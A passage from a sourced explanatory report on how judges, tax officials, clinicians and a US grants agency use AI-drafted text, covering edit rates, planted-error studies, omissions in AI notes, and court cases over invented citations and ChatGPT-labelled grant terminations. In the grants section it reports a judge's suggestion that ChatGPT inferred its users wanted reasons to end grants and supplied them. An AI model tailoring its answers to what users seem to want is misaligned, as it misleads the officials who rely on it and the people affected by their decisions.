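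Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose two districts each resolved 10,000 cases in 2023, and in 2024 the one with trained judges resolved 11,100 while the other resolved 10,500. The estimated effect of the training is the difference of 600 cases, assuming the two districts would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers analyzed all 118 districts together this way, using records from 2021 to 2024 and adjusting for the number of judges and vacancies.

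Going from no trained judges to a fully trained bench would add an estimated 9,239 cases a year. At the median share of 20%, the estimated increase is 1,848 cases a year (0.20 × 9,239).

The result passed several checks. Districts with many trained judges did not differ noticeably from the others before the trial, and the effect remained positive when any one region was left out. But the researchers randomly assigned judges, not districts, so a district's share of trained judges depends partly on the draw and partly on how many of its judges volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may already have been working to clear their backlogs. Comparing only districts with similar numbers of volunteers would help separate the effect of the draw from that of volunteering.

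The size of the effect is also hard to believe. An average district has about 20 judges, so 20% is four people, and 1,848 extra cases is about 460 each. These judges sent roughly 200 prompts each in the first nine months, which would mean more than two extra resolved cases per prompt. Some of the benefit could have come from the course itself or from other AI tools, since the trained judges reported using AI more in general. The district figures cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the training's, because the analysis includes only the targeted group.

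The paper's summary statistics list the share of trained judges with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't be more than 1. This may be only a mistake in the table. But if the calculation included such values, a few districts could largely determine the result. For the district with the highest value, the formula would predict 48 × 9,239, or about 443,000, extra cases. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share, the effect was still positive but just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

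A modest gain is plausible, but the exact figure of 6.3% is much less certain, and so is the claim based on it that every dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50. The researchers built the tool, one of them taught the courses, and they added the court records to their plan after registering the trial. These are reasons to wait for the 2025 records and for someone else to repeat the analysis, though they don't make the result wrong.

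### Appeals and the quality of the judgments

Judges who rush might make more mistakes, which would lead to more appeals. In this trial, the appeal rate fell as the share of trained judges rose. At the median share, it fell by less than 1% from an average of about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. The p-value is 0.082, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Part of the fall in the appeal rate could also be due to timing. If someone appeals in 2025 against a decision from late 2024, the 2024 records include the case but not the appeal. A district that suddenly resolves more cases would therefore have a lower recorded appeal rate for a while, even if its decisions were no better. The number of successful appeals would be a better measure of mistakes, but the records don't yet include it, and Mehmood and colleagues expect those data to take several years.

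The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted for the courses, but the results on AI-generated text, length, readability, legal references and quality cover only 191 to 259 judges. Detection software classified about 15% of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated. The share was about 8.5 percentage points higher for judges with targeted training. The length and readability of the judgments did not change noticeably.

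Judgments contained an estimated 2.9 fewer references to statutes and precedents, on average, than the control group's 7.4. The 95% interval runs from about 9 fewer to 3 more, so the researchers are right that the difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is much too wide to rule out a serious loss of legal support.

To measure quality, the researchers had an OpenAI model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model preferred the later judgment about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample of 90 pairs agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). This is reasonable support for the measure, though a well-written judgment can still reach the wrong result. The difference between the groups narrowly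 missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

### Whether AI changed who won

The trial can't show whether AI text changed the outcome of any case. The court records show how many cases each district resolved, but not who won them. The analysis of the chat logs doesn't trace questions, such as the one about the two brothers, to the judges' rulings. Even if it did, a judge whose ruling matched the chatbot's answer might have ruled the same way without it.

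The researchers also scored the language of the judgments for gender and religious bias and found no significant change. This is reassuring about the wording, but a judge could use neutral language and still refuse bail more often.

Random assignment by judge would let researchers study outcomes if the courts recorded each judge's results. They could compare how often trained and control judges granted bail in similar cases. A difference would show that access and training had changed decisions, but not whether the decisions were better. Finding no difference would not prove that nothing had changed, because the chatbot might have led some judges to grant bail and others to refuse it.

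A more direct test would vary what the chatbot does when a judge asks how to rule. In a random half of such cases, it would propose a result, and in the other half it would only set out the relevant law. The same judges, with the same training, would handle both groups, so a difference in their rulings would come from the proposals.

### Deciding first or getting help along the way

A Shenzhen judge who decides before the model drafts can't anchor on the result in the draft, because the judge chose it. This is an advantage over Nevada's system, and it is why guides for judges often recommend forming a view first. But the draft will hardly ever give the judge a reason to reconsider. In the loan case, the judge has already decided against the cousin when the model begins to write, and the model is used to make that decision look well founded.

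A Pakistani judge can ask the chatbot for help before making up their mind, so it has more chances to change the result. It might find a precedent on cash repayments that the judge didn't know about. It might also give a confident answer about who should win, based on the judge's one-sided account of the facts, and the judge could adopt that answer without checking the footnotes.

The two systems overlap. The Shenzhen software flags contradictions during the hearing, as it did for Fu, and some of the Pakistani judges asked for text only after deciding. A court could combine the useful parts by letting judges use the model to look up law and check the file for contradictions at any time, but not letting it propose a result. After the judge reaches a provisional decision, the model could set out the best case against it before drafting any reasons in its favour. Nobody seems to have tested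 this combination on judges.

The outcome-change rate is a poor measure for Shenzhen, since the judge supplies the draft's result. A more useful measure would be how often judges change their own provisional decision between asking for the draft and signing it. 孟 and 刘 want courts to log everything that AI agents do, so a court that follows the guide should be able to count this. It would then need to compare the rate with that of judges who write their own reasons. If those judges change their minds in 4% of cases and judges with drafts do so in 1%, then writing the reasons would have made judges with drafts reconsider in about three more of every 100 cases.

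## Clinicians' replies to patients, where edits are measured most closely

Courts in Shenzhen could count how often judges change their minds between asking for a draft and signing it, but none seems to have published a count. American hospitals have published a good deal about what clinicians do with drafts. Patients at most US health systems can write to their doctors through an online portal, and since 2023 some systems have used a model to draft the replies. The electronic health record keeps both the draft and the message the clinician sends, so researchers can compare them across thousands of messages. Police departments mostly couldn't make this comparison, because Draft One discarded its drafts.

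Unlike a ruling, a reply to a patient rarely settles anyone's legal rights. The clinician can ignore the draft, and a patient who gets a confusing answer can write back. But the clinician, like the official, is responsible for text that a model wrote, and usually has many more messages waiting.

### Most drafts go unused

At the University of Wisconsin's health system, software sorts each patient message into one of four types, such as test results or medication. It then sends the message to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, along with details such as the patient's age and allergies and the most recent clinical note. The doctor sees the message and GPT-4's draft reply together and can edit the draft or start from scratch. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes this setup and reports how doctors used it. Because GPT-4 receives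 only a small part of the record, its draft can't take account of a symptom from two visits ago unless the latest note or the patient's message mentions it.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected results from similar pilots. The table adds a New York study published later.

| Pilot | Staff | Drafts | Usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
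| Colorado, nine clinics, 2023–24 | 119 | 21,323 | 12% |
| Wisconsin, doctors only, 2023 | 27 | 7,605 | 17.5% |
| New York, 2023–24 | 75 | one for each of 55,000 or more messages | 19.4% |
| Primary care and digestive medicine | 162 | 9,621 | 20% |
| Wisconsin, doctors and nurses, winter 2023–24 | 44 | 2,573 | 35.8% |

All of these drafts date from 2023 or 2024, and GPT-4 wrote them in every pilot except possibly New York's. A current model would write better drafts, but clinicians still might not use them. In Wisconsin, a new prompt cut the share of drafts that doctors marked with a thumbs-down from 12.0% to 8.2%, yet usage fell from 20% to 15%. Afshar and colleagues suspect that the doctors had already formed their opinions of the drafts. Usage more than doubled when 17 nurses joined, but the hospital also gave staff more training then, so the nurses may not account for the whole increase.

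*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) reports that the software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages never got a reply. The New York figure of 19.4% is therefore probably a share of the messages that staff answered, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, staff used only about 4% of the drafts.

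This also affects how much time the drafts save. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for the others. Out of 100 messages, staff would answer about 20 and start about 4 of those replies from a draft, saving roughly 96 seconds in total. Spending one second glancing at each of the other 96 drafts would cancel that saving. The drafts may not even have caused the 24-second difference, because staff chose when to use them and may have done so for easier messages.

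Clinicians often like the tool anyway. In the pilot with 162 staff, reply times didn't change, but scores for workload and exhaustion improved significantly.

### How much clinicians change

Afshar and colleagues report that doctors sent only 2.6% of drafts unchanged or nearly unchanged. That is a share of all 7,605 drafts, including the thousands that nobody used. Among the 1,327 drafts that doctors did use, the share is about 15%:

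| What doctors did with the draft | Drafts | Share of used drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent it unchanged | 18 | 1.4% |
| Changed up to about 2.5% of the text | 184 | 13.9% |
| Changed up to about a third | 502 | 37.8% |
| Changed more than a third | 623 | 46.9% |

The last row is 1,327 minus the other three rows. Nearly half of the used drafts therefore served only as a starting point.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives an example of a heavy edit from another GPT-4 pilot. The 103-word draft, about a sore elbow, mentioned a possible x-ray, physical therapy and where to find test results. The physician sent a 59-word reply. In another case, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. Across the pilot, clinicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages,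 took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth College tried to estimate how much editing drafts from better models would need. They had models answer real and partly synthetic patient messages and compared each draft with a clinician's own reply. A second model checked the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Anything in the reply without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover text in the draft counted as text to delete.

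The best large commercial model in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but 20% of its text matched the clinician's. From these figures, the researchers estimate that its drafts would cut editing by about 26%. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the estimated cut was 24%.

The second figure suggests that the first overstates the work of editing. The method assumes that clinicians want to send exactly the reply they would have written themselves, and by that standard a competent colleague does no better than Gemini. In practice, a doctor might happily send a colleague's good answer, so the first figure counts differences of taste as well as mistakes.

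Accounts of the study have also claimed more than its data support. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, but the researchers didn't time anyone. The article also describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but Seegmiller and colleagues write that their hospital network is not an early adopter and that they could not use their models for live messages.

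Their most useful result is that small models without special prompting or training asked about symptoms in 2% of replies and about medication in 5%, while clinicians did so in 36% and 30%. Instead, the models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies (clinicians, 34%) and a treatment plan in 82% (clinicians, 19%). Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) gives an example from the study. When a 32-year-old woman on reflux medication wrote that she still felt sick, the AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

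These models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and training them on clinicians' preferences raised the shares to 29% and 20%, so the fault can be reduced. But a fluent answer can easily hide the need to ask a question first. In the bakery case, a draft denial could do the same if the right next step was to phone the worker and ask what her supervisor had told her.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

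Hospital logs record how much text clinicians change but not which drafts were wrong. To find out whether physicians catch errors, Biro and colleagues planted some in a simulation published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, including four with errors, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

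According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelt a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave a parent information about stomach viruses when the child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Five of the 20 spotted the problem in the child's case (25%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 49%). With so few physicians and errors, the exact rates are uncertain, but a high catch rate is very unlikely. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

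Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft, enough to look careful in an edit log, and still left the error in.

The physicians weren't treating these patients, and a doctor who knew the child might have thought of diabetes sooner. Biro and colleagues also suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have led the physicians to check less. If so, the problem would get worse as models improve, because doctors would see fewer errors and expect them less. The simulation, with 4 faulty drafts in 18, would also overstate how alert doctors are when perhaps one draft in 100 is dangerous.

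### Heavy editing and missed errors

Wisconsin's doctors rewrote or discarded nearly every draft, while the physicians in the simulation sent most of the errors on to patients. The results differ because the Wisconsin doctors could discard drafts they disliked, and did so more than four times in five, but the physicians in the simulation had to review and edit every draft. Being able to discard drafts is a strong safeguard, but it doesn't catch errors in drafts that read well.

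The Wisconsin figures are also compatible with many missed errors. In a separate experiment, oncologists reported that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts could have caused serious harm. If the same share of the 1,327 drafts used in Wisconsin were that dangerous, and doctors fixed a third of those, about 60 dangerous replies would have gone out and the edit log would look the same. The real number was probably lower, since doctors knew their patients and would have discarded some of the worst drafts, but nobody audited the replies.

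The oncologists' experiment offers some evidence that doctors edit drafts more heavily when they are more dangerous. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, found that doctors made more extensive changes to drafts they rated as more harmful, and proposed edit distance as a way to monitor quality. It is reassuring that doctors rewrite drafts when they see a danger in them. But the same doctors edited the drafts and rated the harm, so a danger they missed would have affected neither the rating nor the edit.

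Most edits to AI-written clinical notes change more than style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial note-taking tools with the signed versions for 200 visits in 2024 and 2025. Orders for tests and procedures changed in 40% of the 713 edited passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Style, such as politeness or how certain the note sounds, changed in about 7%. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams.

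This is good evidence that many clinicians read their notes for substance. But the researchers sampled only edited notes and had no list of the errors that remained, so the study doesn't show what share of errors clinicians caught.

### Edited replies that still follow the draft

Chen and colleagues also tested whether drafts change what doctors tell patients. In 2023 they gave six oncologists invented messages from cancer patients. Each doctor answered 26 messages unaided, then edited GPT-4's replies to 26 others without being told where the replies came from.

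The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two physicians outside the experiment sorted the content into ten categories, such as advice to come in urgently or instructions for self-care. By this measure the edited replies didn't differ significantly from the drafts, but both differed clearly from what the doctors wrote unaided. When doctors worked from a draft, they gave more education and self-care advice and were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what they themselves would do next.

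Some of these changes may be improvements. A busy oncologist might want to explain a side effect at length but not have the time, and the doctors judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without edits. The drop in advice to seek urgent care was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the analysis. All six doctors worked unaided first and with drafts second, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Still, the replies written with drafts differed a lot in content from the unaided ones, and they were closer to the drafts.

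The doctors also agreed with one another more when they edited drafts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of doctors answering the same message scored 0.10 without a draft and 0.52 when both edited one. Chen and colleagues suggest that more consistent care could be a benefit, but two people who start from the same text will tend to agree even if that text is wrong. Nevada's claim that its appeals tool improved consistency has the same weakness. If a court gave every judge the same model's draft, the judges would probably agree more whether or not they were right more often.

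### What goes missing from clinical notes

AI note-takers for doctors work like those that British social workers use, and their drafts leave out details more often than they invent them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Physicians in the pilot rated 356 draft notes, usually within hours of the visit. They reported an omission in 18% of the notes and a hallucination in 11.5%. About 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

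The 18% includes only omissions that the physicians noticed, so the true rate is probably higher. Newer models seem to have reduced hallucinations more than omissions. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study that found hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and omissions in 25.

Doctors seem to spend much of their editing effort filling gaps in the notes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added about 18,100 words to 248 notes and deleted about 2,300. Some additions, such as what the doctor saw while examining the patient, were probably never said aloud, so the software couldn't have recorded them.

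Many researchers, including O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) in *For the record*, their review of these tools, suspect that reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements. There is little direct evidence for this. In Biro's simulation, the planted-error experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught both kinds of error about equally often. No experiment has yet convincingly shown a gap for clinicians reading longer documents.

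There is better evidence that reviewers miss many omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe software that flags unsupported sentences in a summary and important sentences missing from it. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, clinicians working without the software found 50.4% of the omissions. Clinicians using it found 60.3% themselves, and together the clinicians and the software caught 79.0%. Reviews took no longer with the software. The study doesn't report what share of false statements clinicians caught without it.

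The software helps less with long documents. Bedi and colleagues set it to leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average. For hospital discharge summaries, this meant flagging about 236 of the roughly 359 sentences in the average set of source notes. Checking two-thirds of the notes saves a reader little over reading them all. A looser target would produce fewer flags but let more omissions through.

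Doctors also disagree about what counts as an omission. Two doctors reviewed the facts that the tool by Lin and colleagues had flagged as missing. Of the omissions that at least one doctor confirmed, both confirmed only about half. An office that wants to measure how many omissions its approvers catch would first have to decide which facts a summary must include. That may be easier for a benefits claim, where the law lists what the claimant has to prove, than for a hospital stay.

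### What officials would do differently

Of these figures, usage rates are the least likely to apply to officials. A doctor who dislikes a draft can type 34 words instead, but a Nevada referee who rejects one has to revise a whole ruling. Officials will probably use nearly every draft they get, so they would lack the protection Wisconsin's doctors had when they ignored most of theirs.

The one-third catch rate won't transfer exactly either, because it depends on the task. Physicians answering mail mostly missed a misspelt drug name, while the online volunteers in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, who only had to check figures against a table, caught most errors such as swapped digits. An official who must compare a draft with the file point by point should catch more errors than one who must clear 40 cases by Friday, even with the same training and the same drafts.

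Clinicians also get feedback that many officials lack. A patient whose nausea continues will write again or return to the clinic, so the doctor may learn that the first answer was wrong. A benefits officer usually learns of a mistake only if the claimant appeals, and even then the appeal may go to someone else.

Officials also seem likely to keep most of a draft's content when they edit it, and may keep more than clinicians do. Oncologists mostly kept the content of GPT-4's replies, even though they had their own habits and years of experience with similar patients. A new caseworker handling an unfamiliar type of claim has less experience to check the draft against.

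Editing also varies too much from person to person for one average to describe an office. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty, and some may reflect who physicians expect to read the note. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced closer scrutiny from lawyers and insurers, or needed more complex reasoning, reported spending more effort on corrections. If officials behave the same way, they will give drafts the least attention in cases they don't expect anyone to appeal, such as claims by people without a lawyer.

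Agencies could copy the Davis survey with little staff time, since physicians needed a median of 38 seconds to record the errors they had found in a draft and how serious the errors were. A benefits office that asked for this on one draft in 20 would soon know which kinds of error its staff notice. To learn which kinds they miss, it would have to plant errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did.

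## Signed orders and terminations that carried machine errors

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges each issued an order that contained errors. Members of their staff had used chatbots to prepare the orders, and nobody in either judge's office caught the mistakes before the orders became public. Both judges later explained in writing what had gone wrong, so the drafts can be traced most of the way from the chatbot to the public record.

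### Two orders that skipped review

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of mistakes in his opinion. The opinion contained quotations that do not appear in the court decisions it cited, and it gave the wrong outcome for some earlier cases that judges had in fact dismissed. Grassley (2025), who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, repeated the list in a letter asking Neals to explain.

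It also attributed two statements to the defendants that, according to their lawyers, nobody had accused them of making. One was that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Securities cases usually depend on what a company told investors, so a made-up company statement can do more damage than a made-up precedent.

On 20 July Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, in a civil rights case. Grassley (2025) wrote to him that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute, made factual claims that the record did not support, and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case.

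Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) replied in October:

| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity, an AI search tool |
| Stated purpose | Legal research | Drafting from public documents in the case |
| Who noticed the errors | The defendants' lawyers | The defendants |
| Public for | 23 days | 3 days |
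| Changes afterwards | Written ban on generative AI, stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printouts of the cited cases |

Neals called the release "human error", and Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight". In both offices, drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check. Each judge wrote that an early draft had gone onto the public docket without that review. Neither judge explained who had put it there or whether he himself had read it first. Their letters, dated a day apart, share some sentences almost word for word, so they may not be fully independent.

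If the judges are right, no reviewer checked the drafts, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how many errors their normal review would catch. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, by contrast, physicians did review the faulty replies and missed two-thirds of the errors.

Neals wrote that the intern used ChatGPT for legal research, but case law research would not normally produce quotations from the defendants. The intern may also have asked ChatGPT about the facts or had it write part of the opinion. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes both orders as drafted with AI. Grassley had asked for the cause of each misstatement, but Neals did not address them individually.

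The new safeguards only partly address the errors. Neals already had a verbal ban on generative AI, the intern's law school had its own, and the intern broke both. A written ban makes the rule clear, but the office still depends on staff to admit they used a chatbot. In Mississippi, printing the cited cases would have caught none of the errors on Grassley's list, since none concerned a cited case. The second clerk could catch them by comparing the draft with the case file.

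Both judges took their flawed orders off the public docket, saying they did not want anyone to rely on them. According to Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025), Wingate at first refused to explain the errors and called them "clerical". He later wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not a mistake in the legal reasoning. Neals issued a new opinion on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the case. Grassley complained that it never mentioned the withdrawn opinion, but Neals pointed to a footnote that does.

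Neals reached the same result twice, which is only weak evidence that the errors did not decide the case. A judge who has already announced a result may find it hard to approach the same question afresh.

### Indian tax orders with invented judgments

In India, tax officials have signed decisions based on court judgments that don't exist. KMG Wires, a company in Mumbai's jurisdiction, declared an income of 3.09 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million) for one tax year. In March 2025 an officer of the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which handles tax assessments without meeting the taxpayer, assessed it at 27.91 crore, about nine times as much. TaxHeal's *Delhi High Court Quashes Assessment Order Based on AI-Generated Precedents* gives these figures, though its title names the wrong court. Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* gives 27.91 crore as the tax demanded, but it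 appears to be the assessed income.

The officer justified adding to the company's income by citing three judgments that, in the court's words, "do not exist at all". The tax department conceded this and suggested that the references were an inadvertent error that it had later corrected. The invented judgments seem to be the main evidence that the officer used AI. They are strong evidence, but they don't identify the tool or show how much of the order it wrote.

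The officer had also treated purchases worth 2.15 crore rupees, about 9% of the income the officer added, as unverifiable because the supplier had supposedly not answered an official request. The supplier had replied and sent evidence, and the department admitted that the officer had not considered the reply, according to the case note *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC* (2025). Nobody has shown that software caused this omission, and officials also overlook letters without using software. But it is the same kind of error as leaving the text message out of the bakery file, and a reader of the assessment could not have found it without knowing that the supplier had replied.

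On 6 October 2025, in *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*, the Bombay High Court cancelled a tax assessment that cited invented judgments, along with the demand for payment and a penalty notice. It told the officer to start again by issuing a new notice of the proposed changes, hearing the company and giving reasons for the decision. A summary published with the ruling lists other faults, including a reply that the officer ignored and an addition to income that the officer had never put to the company. The assessment would therefore probably have failed even if the cited judgments had been real. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* led with the AI, as did most headlines about the case.

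The court also warned officials who decide people's rights not to rely blindly on AI output. The Delhi High Court cited this case in *MS J M Jain Prop Sh Jeetmal Choraria versus Union of India*, when it told the income tax and sales tax authorities to verify every judgment before issuing a notice or completing an assessment.

Tribunals have made the same mistake. The Supreme Court of India opened its judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) by observing that a tribunal had "yet again" relied on fake precedents generated by AI. It set aside the judgment of the National Company Law Tribunal, which hears company and insolvency cases, and also the judgment on appeal, which had not corrected the error.

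### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that pays for research, archives and exhibitions, ended more than 1,400 grants to scholars, museums and libraries within a few days. The grants were worth over $100 million. The recipients had no citations to look up. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January, chose most of the grants to end. The judge who heard two lawsuits over the terminations reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

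Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then used ChatGPT to find reasons to end grants that the staff had rated "not applicable".

Fox gave ChatGPT only the short project descriptions in the NEH spreadsheet, not the applications or the expert reviews. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had read the applications. With each description he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and included an explanation. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

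| Project | Reason for the DEI label |
|---|---|
| Restoring the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates "the historic architecture and culture of Dutch colonial period" |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | "Contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitising radio recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
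| A whaling museum's new pavilion with a whale skeleton | Creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced city officials |

Most of these reasons are true. Restoring the house would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture, and the edition would help people understand Roman law. The mistake is treating such facts as a connection to DEI, so a program that checked the answers for invented facts would have passed nearly all of them.

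Much of the fault lies in the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether a project related to DEI "at all". Almost any project about people does, and ChatGPT had no way to indicate that the connection was trivial. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred that its users wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them. That is plausible, but the wording alone would explain many of the results. Rerunning the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a scale from 0 to 10 could test this.

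Nobody seems to have enforced even the length limit on ChatGPT's answers. Its answer about the plastics industry, which ended with the tag "#DEI", was nearly 180 characters long.

### The acting chairman's name

DOGE staff gave the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. He noticed that some were weak. On 1 April he emailed Fox that the agency had no justification for cancelling a project where the stated reason showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation.

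DOGE staff then wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name in the signature line with his permission, and sent the notices from an email account outside the agency. McDonald caught some of the errors but had no power to correct them. He later testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon rejected this because the emails contradicted it.

The form letter said that the grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities". It did not include ChatGPT's reason, so the director of the Albany project, for example, could not reply that a Dutch colonial house has nothing to do with DEI. Asylum claimants in Britain are in a similar position because they don't see the summaries of their interviews.

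It is harder to tell how many grants ended because of ChatGPT. McMahon found that DOGE marked 1,057 grants as related to DEI and ended them on that basis alone. But DOGE also ended several hundred unlabeled grants because the Biden administration had awarded them. It spared only about 40 from that period, so a "no" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. DOGE would probably have ended many of the 1,057 anyway, and ChatGPT mainly gave its users reasons for terminations they already wanted.

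The government argued in court that ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported her finding that DOGE "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's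 *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because ending a grant over its viewpoint would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had labelled every project correctly. She did not rule that officials may never use AI to review grants. The ruling strongly supports the view that officials answer for a model's output when they adopt it, but it gives little guidance on how carefully they must check a draft whose purpose is lawful.

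### How the errors came to light

| Decision | Who exposed the error | What gave it away | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix opinion | Defendants' lawyers | Quotations missing from the cited sources | After 22 days |
| Mississippi order | Defendants | Wrong parties, unknown witnesses and other errors | Within 3 days |
| KMG Wires assessment | The company | Judgments nobody could find and a reply the officer ignored | Court ruled after about 6 months |
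| Humanities grants | Plaintiffs' lawyers, with the court's help | Internal spreadsheets and testimony | After about 9 months |

The use of AI in the grant terminations took longest to come to light because the government held the evidence. It first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered a fuller search in December 2025, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents in January. If the grantees had not sued, or had accepted the 27 documents, the public might never have learned about the prompt.

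In all four cases, the person who exposed the error was harmed by the decision and was able to fight it. This was partly true of the faulty child protection report in Victoria, where the lawyer who noticed the problem worked for the department that had written the report. Many people who receive official decisions have no lawyer, and most people sued over debts in Los Angeles never respond.

An invented citation is the easiest of these errors to find. A lawyer can search for the case in a legal database in a minute or two, without seeing the official's file or knowing anything about the dispute. The tax department could also hardly defend citing a judgment that doesn't exist, though it could dispute how it should treat a supplier's evidence.

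A slanted selection of facts can be hard to see. In the bakery case, a denial could cite only real cases, quote them correctly and still leave out the text message. Slanted wording can be even harder to see, and Rickman needed hundreds of matched records to find it in Gemma's summaries.

Public incidents can give a very misleading picture of which errors are common. Suppose an office issues 1,000 decisions, of which 10 cite an invented case and 100 leave out a decisive fact. If people discover 8 of the invented cases and 2 of the omissions, the public record will contain four times as many invented cases as omissions, although omissions were ten times as common. These numbers are made up, and the incidents give no way to estimate the real ones. The tests of medical summaries are better evidence that omissions are common.

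The number of scandals could also fall without the drafts becoming much fairer. As more offices use software that checks citations and quotations, officials should sign fewer drafts that cite invented cases, but omissions will still get through.

### How many such decisions are there?

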